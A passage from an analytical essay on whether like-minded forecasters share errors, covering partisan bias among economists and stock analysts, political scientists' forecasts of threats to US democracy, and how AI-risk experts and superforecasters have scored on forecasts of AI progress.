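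Few of the tournament's questions were ideologically divisive. They covered topics such as Serbia's application to join the European Union and the gap between German and Spanish bond yields. American liberals and conservatives have no obvious reason to disagree about either, so a politically mixed team would have had little advantage even if mixing helps on divisive questions.

### Has anyone randomised teams by ideology?

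No known tournament has randomly assigned forecasters to politically like-minded or mixed teams. The Good Judgment Project randomly chose which forecasters worked in teams, but it did not assign them by their politics. The later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament grouped people by expertise and forecasting record.

The closest experiment is Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan's *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (2021). They surveyed people on 29 traits, including left-right politics, their friends' politics, age, education and personality. They then randomly assigned people with typical profiles to groups with either the participants most like them or those least like them. Everyone answered eight questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, first alone, then after searching the web, and finally after discussion.

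Similar people's forecasts were more closely correlated than dissimilar people's after the participants searched the web, but not before. The groups worked under time pressure on unfamiliar questions, so similar people may have looked for and found the same information. This is direct evidence that similarity can produce correlated forecasts, although it doesn't show that politics was the trait responsible.

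The effect on accuracy depended on group size. In groups of about 25, the estimated Brier score was 0.045 with dissimilar members and 0.085 with similar ones, again halved to match the scale used here. When Pescetelli and colleagues combined the forecasts of several groups of about five that had worked separately, the score was 0.051 with dissimilar members and 0.035 with similar ones, the best of the four results. Small mixed groups may not have had enough time to settle their disagreements.

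The evidence for these differences is weak. There was only one large group of each kind, and neither the benefit of diversity nor its dependence on group size remained statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) isolated the effect of varied opinions more cleanly. In this experiment, 518 members of the public forecast trends in climate, the economy and war, then read what they believed were the forecasts and reasons of five teammates. The researchers had adapted these from experts' answers and randomly assigned each person to see either a similar or a varied set. Variety had no detectable effect on accuracy.

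That isn't surprising, because the participants hardly reacted to their supposed teammates. They revised only 10% of their forecasts after reading similar views and 7% after reading varied ones. They also couldn't argue with anyone, and the opinions they read differed in their reasoning, not in their writers' party. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real teams, and even weaker evidence about the effect of a team's political makeup.

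A tournament could run the missing test with existing methods if its organisers asked about ideology at registration. The main obstacle is sample size. In its second year, the Good Judgment Project put slightly more than 200 people in each of its team conditions, or only about 14 teams of 15. That was enough to detect the large benefit of working in a team, but might not be enough to detect a smaller benefit of working with political opponents.

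## Forecasts by experts whose political leanings can be inferred

Researchers who cannot ask forecasters about their politics can sometimes infer their party from public records. They can then check whether members of the same party make the same mistakes, which the average scores for left and right in Tetlock's study could not show.

### Economists and growth

The Wall Street Journal has surveyed economists at banks, consulting firms and universities since the 1980s, and it publishes their forecasts by name. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used the names to find out which party the economists supported. According to slides on an earlier version of the paper (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023), the researchers looked at voter registration files, political donations and jobs in presidential administrations, and counted donors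 as partisan if more than 80% of their donations went to one party. After dropping people with mixed or conflicting records, they had 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans out of 233 forecasters. The later sample started from more than 300, according to Lakdawala.

Under Republican presidents, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, a gap equal to 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* Under Democratic presidents, the two groups' forecasts were similar. The table gives figures from the 2023 slides for forecasts made two quarters ahead. The last column shows how far each group's average forecast typically was from actual growth.

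| President | Forecasters | Average growth forecast | Typical error of the party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrats | 2.60% | 1.33 points |
| Democrat | Republicans | 2.64% | 1.39 points |
| Republican | Democrats | 2.68% | 2.96 points |
| Republican | Republicans | 3.11% | 3.16 points |

Democrats' forecasts hardly depended on who was president, so nearly all the shift came from Republicans. The gap remained when the researchers excluded any one president from the analysis. Economists also became relatively more optimistic when their party gained ground in midterm elections, which can change control of Congress but not the presidency.

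Republicans' optimism made them less accurate. Under Republican presidents, their average forecast was 0.20 points further from the truth than the Democrats', compared with 0.06 points under Democratic presidents. Some of this was bad luck, because all four US recessions in the period began under Republican presidents, so anyone more optimistic in those years was likely to score worse. Kay and colleagues found that recessions did not explain the gap between the parties' forecasts, but recessions may still explain the gap in accuracy.

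These figures allow a rough comparison of like-minded and mixed panels. Under Republican presidents, the average of the two parties' forecasts would have missed by at most 3.06 points, halfway between the parties' errors. Adding an equal number of Democrats to a panel of Republicans would have reduced its error by at least 0.10 points. Adding Republicans to a panel of Democrats would probably have increased its error by about as much. Either change is tiny compared with the error of about three points that both parties made, so most of the error had nothing to do with party.

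### Why growth and not inflation

Kay and colleagues found no partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which forecasters combine new evidence with a prior, meaning what they believed before they saw the evidence. In its simplest form,

forecast = (1 − k) × evidence + k × prior

where k is the weight on the prior. The noisier the evidence, the larger k should be.

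Suppose a Republican economist's prior is 4% growth, a Democrat's is 2%, and the latest data indicate 2.5%. If the data are noisy and k, the weight on the prior, is 0.2, the Republican forecasts 2.8% and the Democrat 2.4%. If the data are precise and k is 0.02, they forecast 2.53% and 2.49%. The two still disagree just as much about how the economy works, but their forecasts are nearly the same. Growth data are noisier than data on the other three variables, so political leanings should affect growth forecasts most.

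*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) finds a similar pattern among households, using surveys covering 12 American presidential elections. People's expectations for the national economy reversed along party lines when the White House changed hands, but their expectations for their own finances, about which they have much better evidence, did not.

The model also predicts that a partisan gap in inflation forecasts will open when inflation becomes hard to predict. Republican economists did forecast higher inflation than Democratic economists as prices rose under Joe Biden, which is some evidence for this. Over the whole period, the estimated gap was 0.10 points in the partisan direction. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is so imprecise that the gap could also be 0.3 points. Kay and colleagues raised another explanation in 2023, which is that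 economists think politicians affect growth more than they affect the other variables.

Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news. Kay and colleagues conclude that these economists sincerely believe tax cuts raise growth more than Democrats think, and are not just favouring their party. If so, a like-minded panel lacks someone who doubts that theory, and a sceptical Republican would correct its forecast as well as a Democrat would.

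### Analysts and chief executives

Stock analysts forecast the earnings of companies whose chief executives may or may not share their politics. Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, matched analysts and chief executives to voter records and compared analysts who covered the same company in the same year. Compared with analysts who shared the chief executive's party, those from a different party forecast earnings 9–10% lower and made errors 12–15% larger.

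Duchin and Lee took several steps to rule out other explanations. The same analyst was more pessimistic about companies run by political opponents than about companies run by allies. When a company appointed a new chief executive, analysts from the other party lowered their forecasts relative to analysts from the executive's own party. The politics of the previous chief executive made no difference. The evidence on accuracy was weaker when they compared each analyst's own forecasts for different companies, and it was no longer significant when the sample included only Democrats and Republicans.

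The 9–10% figure may also overstate the bias. It measures each forecast's distance from the company's median forecast as a percentage of the median. If the median is one cent a share, an analyst who forecasts zero is 100% below it, so a few companies with tiny earnings could inflate the average. When Duchin and Lee measured the gap in standard deviations instead, it was only about 0.04. If forecasts follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen ally of the chief executive would make the higher forecast about 51% of the time.

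They also estimate that party accounts for about a third of the disagreement among analysts. But a typical company in the sample had only about two analysts a year. If one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, any difference between them will look like a difference between parties, even if one is more pessimistic for reasons unrelated to party.

Duchin and Lee found that analysts forecast less accurately when their politics opposed the chief executive's. They used a language model to classify executives' statements in calls with analysts. Opponents reacted more strongly than allies to bad news about the company, but less strongly to bad news about the wider economy. This could happen even when analysts did not know the executive's party, because their own politics affected which statements they found believable. Opponents' extra suspicion made their forecasts worse, although they might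 still have noticed flaws that allies missed.

The study found that analysts whose politics differed from those of most colleagues at their brokerage were about 25% more likely to leave, and nearly 70% of those who left joined a brokerage where most analysts shared their party. This suggests that mixed groups are hard to maintain. The study did not compare the average forecast of a mixed group of analysts with that of a like-minded one.

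### Political scientists and threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed faculty at American universities about the state of US democracy since 2017. It also asks them to estimate the probability of specific events, such as political violence over an election result that kills more than ten people. For *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little worked with the group to check 69 forecasts of events that would clearly harm democracy. The average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%.

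The experts' individual forecasts were too high across the whole range. Events they put below 10% received an average forecast of 5% and happened 3% of the time. Events they put at 40–50% happened less than 25% of the time, and those above 90% happened 61% of the time. Ordinary overconfidence doesn't fully explain this pattern, because unlikely events would then have happened more often than forecast.

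As a group, though, the experts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, one happened. Of the 16 above 75%, all but three did. By subtraction, only about one of the 13 events in between happened. The experts' alarm was therefore justified when they were nearly sure an event would happen, but mostly unjustified when they thought it somewhat more likely than not.

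To correct for this, Little used past forecasts to fit a curve showing how often events with a given forecast happened. The correction barely changes a forecast of 98%, but it cuts 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Forecast | Uncorrected | Corrected for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Taking the median alone removed much less error than taking the median and applying the correction, as one would expect if the experts shared a bias. The uncorrected median scored 0.17, no better than giving every event a 22% chance, the rate at which such events happen. The corrected median did much better, at 0.10, but Little seems to have fitted the curve to the same events he used to score it, so that score probably overstates its accuracy.

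### Was the profession too like-minded?

The Liberty Nation opinion article *experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* presents the experts' pessimism about democracy as a sign of political bias. On this view, left-leaning political scientists overestimated the danger from Donald Trump because hardly any of their colleagues disagreed.

Bright Line Watch does not ask its experts which party they support, so the evidence about their politics is indirect. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the experts strongly support statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and a plan to elect presidents by national popular vote. In 2019 these proposals were among the most popular of their kind with Democrats. Honeycutt and Jussim cite party registrations showing that neighbouring disciplines such as economics and sociology also lean left. Most of the experts therefore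 probably lean left, though the size of that majority is uncertain.

The experts do not always share Democrats' views, however. In July 2026, they rated US democracy 60 out of 100 on average, close to the 59 from Republican members of the public and well above the 50 from Democrats. They also sometimes criticise Democrats. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), 92% of the experts called a Republican plan to redraw Texas's electoral districts a threat to democracy, but 38% also called the Democrats' response in California a threat, more than the 32% who called it a benefit.

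Differences among the experts suggest that knowledge affected accuracy, as well as outlook. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and most accurate, although they still overestimated the chance of harmful events by almost 20 percentage points. People from outside political science or its main subfields were the most pessimistic and scored only slightly better than someone who always said 50%. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys did better than those who had completed one or two. The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest were also especially pessimistic and inaccurate. They may have been further left than their colleagues, or just gloomier.

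The choice of events makes any explanation harder to test. Bright Line Watch mostly asked about alarming possibilities, and being asked about something can make it seem more likely. People who know little about an event may also answer 50%, which is too high if most such events are rare. The experts might therefore have overestimated the chance of good events too. Little could not check this because the surveys included only nine events that were not clearly harmful.

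The outcomes are also correlated. Many of the October 2024 questions concerned the election and its aftermath, and Trump's clear win and Kamala Harris's quick concession removed several dangers at once. If the correlation between any two outcomes were just 0.1, the 69 events would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. If nine independent events each had a 45% chance, two or fewer would happen about 15% of the time. Little thinks chance is an unlikely explanation because the experts were too pessimistic in all four surveys.

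The experts shared an error, but the analysis does not test whether they shared it because of their politics. Testing that would require forecasts from conservative political scientists with similar expertise. Asking about events that worry conservatives would also help show whether the experts underestimated the likelihood of those events.

### Forecasts for Trump's second term

Trump's return to office provides new events to test the correction on. In Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024), the experts gave a median probability of 98% that his administration would suspend at least one prosecution over the 2020 election or the January 6 attack on the Capitol. This happened within weeks, when Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the attack. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, would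 be removed by June 2025. She kept her job, so the corrected forecast of 14% was much more accurate.

The experts gave a 75% chance that the administration would direct the Justice Department to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat. The department has since prosecuted Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, which arguably counts. But a narrower version of the question, limited to people such as former presidents and congressional leaders, was still unresolved in August 2026. Other forecasts could take years to resolve, including a 79% chance that Trump will pardon himself and a 45% chance that he will try to stay in office after January 2029.

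In February 2025, Bright Line Watch began using detailed rules for deciding whether a forecast event had happened, and put the same questions to Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. Its *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 51% chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026, and a 40% chance that he would use his constitutional power to adjourn Congress. Metaculus forecasters gave 20% and 8%. Trump did neither in 2025, so the experts' forecasts were less accurate on both questions.

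After correction, the experts' forecasts were fairly close to those on Metaculus, with a correlation of 0.66. The two still differed most on whether the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as FBI director and whether either chamber of Congress would pass new limits on voting. Metaculus forecasters gave both events higher probabilities than the corrected expert forecasts, and both happened. In April 2025, the House passed a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote.

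A downward correction improves the score for events that do not happen and worsens it for those that do, so a few cases cannot show whether it is the right size. It could also become too large if harmful events became more common after 2024. A larger set of questions provides a rough check. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 harmful events that Bright Line Watch and Metaculus were tracking for 2025–2026 had happened, or 30%. Four of these had already happened when the project began. Of the other 33, seven had happened, or 21%, which is close to the earlier 22%, but four months remained. The experts had not forecast most of these events, so this checks how common such events are, not how accurate the experts were.

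### Comparison with AI forecasters

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch compared the experts with Metaculus and three AI forecasting systems on six questions. The AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, had all ranked among the top ten in large Metaculus tournaments. The forecasts broadly agreed on four questions. On one of these, they ranged from 46% to 61% for the chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent in 2027–2028.

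The experts' corrected forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The Metaculus forecast was 17%, and the AI systems' median was 37%. Metaculus had the highest forecast, 45%, for the chance that Trump or another official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The forecasts from the experts and the AI systems were 11–24%.

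The experts' corrected forecasts were therefore no more pessimistic than those of the other forecasters. But the correction had already removed much of the experts' pessimism, and agreement between forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate. The AI systems aren't a politically neutral standard either, since they learned from text that people wrote. Their average forecasts over the full set of questions for 2027–2028 also differed, at 42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen.

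The AI systems were more clearly useful for detecting errors. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 7% chance, although Nancy Lacore, who had recently left the Navy as a vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress months earlier. Preseen and FutureSearch identified her candidacy as meeting the criteria, but Mantic did not mention it. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question. Evidence from FutureSearch and Preseen led Metaculus to cancel a third question because of faulty wording. On four more questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities on the grounds that existing evidence might already meet the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found that evidence insufficient.

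## AI risk forecasters: who they are and how they have scored

People who study whether AI might kill or disempower humanity form a fairly small community with its own funders, online forums and career advisers. Its members usually put that risk far higher than superforecasters do, and critics suspect that they have persuaded one another to believe this. Part of this suspicion can now be tested because the dates for many forecasts of AI capabilities have passed, though those for most forecasts of catastrophe have not.

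### The people and their outlook

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in 2019, about 72% of respondents identified as left or centre-left and about 3% as right or centre-right. Around 80% favoured consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, compared with about three in ten professional philosophers in a 2020 survey. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers in 2024 and found few conservatives in either group.

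The community is therefore homogeneous in both politics and moral outlook. Moral outlook seems more likely than politics to cause a shared error about AI, since left and right have no settled positions on when machines will match human experts. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations has a strong reason to study human extinction even if it is improbable, but that concern is no reason to think extinction likely.

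The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has done much of the work comparing this community's forecasts with other people's. It received much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with roots in effective altruism that has also been the largest funder of work on AI risk. A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, but the institute still published the presumably unwelcome finding that superforecasters consider AI much less dangerous than the experts do.

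### The charge of insularity

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the best-known version of the charge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining the hope of transforming humanity through technology, the moral aim of maximising total well-being, and the view that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three, yet the field's estimates and priorities could affect everyone. Cremer also wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish, partly because colleagues worried about losing funding. Discouraging authentic dissent in this way costs a field some of its ability to catch errors.

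In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Someone might learn about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from a charity that shares the forum's outlook, and then do research that the same circle funds and reviews. A mistake could plausibly spread this way and go unchallenged. But neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Cremer and Kemp compared the community's forecasts with outcomes, so they did not show that it makes more mistakes than anyone else.

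Effective altruists reply that they invite criticism, and in 2022 they ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of their ideas. The prizes encouraged critics to speak, but the judges came from the movement and may have favoured objections they already partly accepted. A better reply is that concern about AI extends well beyond the movement. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

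Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey cannot show whether learning the concepts makes people more concerned.

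### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which the organisers later combined into mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team saw another team's arguments. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

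The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The widest gap was on AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

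Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of debate. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, and think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, as the risk of being proved wrong became more remote. Two findings support this explanation. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

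The second finding is what one would expect from an insular community. People who talk almost entirely to others who think AI is dangerous will probably overestimate how many people agree. Yet the superforecasters may have been insular as well. When the organisers asked participants to predict one another's long-run forecasts, superforecasters did better overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are also a small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

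The format made persuasion harder too. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled exchanging written comments in groups of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of closed minds than it would be if the participants had argued in person.

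### Who took part, and how the organisers asked

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a weak sign of belief, but the difference is large enough that the experts' median forecast may partly reflect the movement's views rather than those of their professions.

The experts who stayed to the end may also have differed from those who left. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose that half of 100 experts think the risk is high and half think it is low. If 20 of the worried experts and 31 of the unworried ones leave, 30 worried and 19 unworried experts remain. The median estimate is then a high one, although nobody has changed their mind. No one knows whether the real dropouts followed this pattern.

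Estimates of low probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. If participants started from that number, their errors would be correlated even if their politics and philosophy varied.

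### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted current trends would continue.

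Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth measure is whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Midpoint |
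|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% |

If we treat each group's average as a single forecast of an event that happened, the superforecasters' squared error is (1 − 0.097)², or 0.815, and the experts' is (1 − 0.246)², or 0.569. Pooling the two groups equally would have given a squared error of 0.686, better than the superforecasters alone but worse than the experts alone. A forecast of 50% would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than all three.

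Pooling the two groups' forecasts barely reduced the error. The squared error of a pooled forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. Here the average was 0.692 and the variance was only 0.006. The groups disagreed, but both underestimated AI progress. Pooling would have helped much more if the panel had included people who overestimated progress.

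The experts' lead on AI is less impressive than it looks. All four measures rose with the same wave of progress in language models, so doing well on them is closer to one success than to four. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect fast progress in whatever field they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

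Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. This is evidence against the idea that worried people are generally poor forecasters, and equally against the idea that the best forecasters have recognized the worry as unfounded. Karger and colleagues suspect a bias that appears only when the answer is decades away, and these results don't rule that out.

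### Sceptics and worriers work together

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

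The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Neither side moved much toward the other during the study. Answering one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Both sides can therefore learn a lot about AI over the next few years and still disagree almost as much as they do now.

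The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics took the long-term risk seriously but doubted that disaster would come this century, so the groups disagreed much less than a reader would conclude from their forecasts for 2100 alone.

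There is no obvious way to pool forecasts this far apart. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, gives 1.7%. The first result is about half the concerned group's forecast, while the second method gives much more weight to the sceptics' confidence. The organiser of a panel with members from both sides would have to choose between these methods, and that choice could matter more than the exact number of members from each side.

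### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger and more varied panel about AI roughly every month. It reports that the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters at launch, along with 1,400 members of the public. The policy group included staff from organisations close to the AI risk community, such as GovAI, and from critics of it, such as AI Now.

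The institute compared the expert groups' answers to questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, while about 20 would be expected by chance. The institute regards the result as similar to chance. Small differences between professions may exist, but economists were not consistently more sceptical than people from AI companies. Experts within each profession still disagreed widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Choosing experts from different professions is therefore a poor way to get a range of opinions on such a panel.

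The Forecasting Research Institute initially misdescribed an early result from its LEAP panel. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. Panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that this scenario best matched reality. Someone who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose it would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Because the panel also judges its own forecasts, members who share a mistaken idea of what AI can do could all agree that they had been right.

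#### Events moved people more than arguments did

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where 7 is the "technology of the decade" and 8 the "technology of the century". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of paid persuasion in the 2022 tournament had produced no comparable narrowing, although its questions were about much more remote events.

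Superforecasters used to be more sceptical about AI progress than the experts, but on some questions they now expect it sooner. Asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2028 and its experts 2030. The superforecasters also expected slightly earlier agreement that AI could outperform the top tenth of professionals at almost all non-physical work, with a median of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050.

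#### Forecasts of harm and benefit

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts the panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The experts' estimate was lower than the superforecasters', which is the opposite of what one would expect from an insular community of worried experts, at least for harms of this size.

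If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median forecast rises to 10% if progress is rapid.

The same panel also expects large benefits from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July 2026 survey, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 by 2050 instead of 1.65 million. These experts apparently expect AI to have powerful effects, both good and bad, rather than being gloomy about the future in general.

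### Scoring the forecasts of AI progress

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Todd is a member of the panel and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments these leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

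The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. The panel's experts were closer. Their median forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. If the September result counts as a yes on the panel's question, the median forecast has a squared error of 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, for an error of 0.036 or less, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less, for an error of at least 0.49. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

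Todd and the panel also underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the exact percentage means little, but the experts had not expected that level until 2030.

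Later forecasts were closer, at least in the short term. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

Todd traces the low forecasts he made in early 2025 to two mistakes. He did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmarks improve. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the equivalent rise from 10% would end closer to 20% than to 12%. People of any party or philosophy can make these mistakes, so a politically mixed panel would have made them too unless some of its members knew better.

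Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario written by forecasters who are very worried about AI, described a rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70–90%. At a pace of 75%, something they expected to take 12 months would take 16. They still underestimated revenue. Their scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

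On the pace of progress, the most worried forecasters mostly erred in the opposite direction from the superforecasters, so a panel with both would probably have done better than the superforecasters alone. The 2022 tournament lacked such a mixture on AI. But *AI 2027* described what its authors considered the most likely course of events rather than a median forecast, and they graded it themselves. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and many of them depend on the same surge in AI abilities.

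The economic forecasts were more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on overall employment or economic growth by late 2026, and judges that there have been none. Forecasters who underestimated how well AI would do on exams did not necessarily underestimate its effects on everyday life, so a poor record on benchmarks is limited evidence about their other forecasts.

### Why forecasts of catastrophe are different

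Todd's results do not show that the worried community is right about catastrophe, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon be very capable and still be wrong that people will lose control of it.

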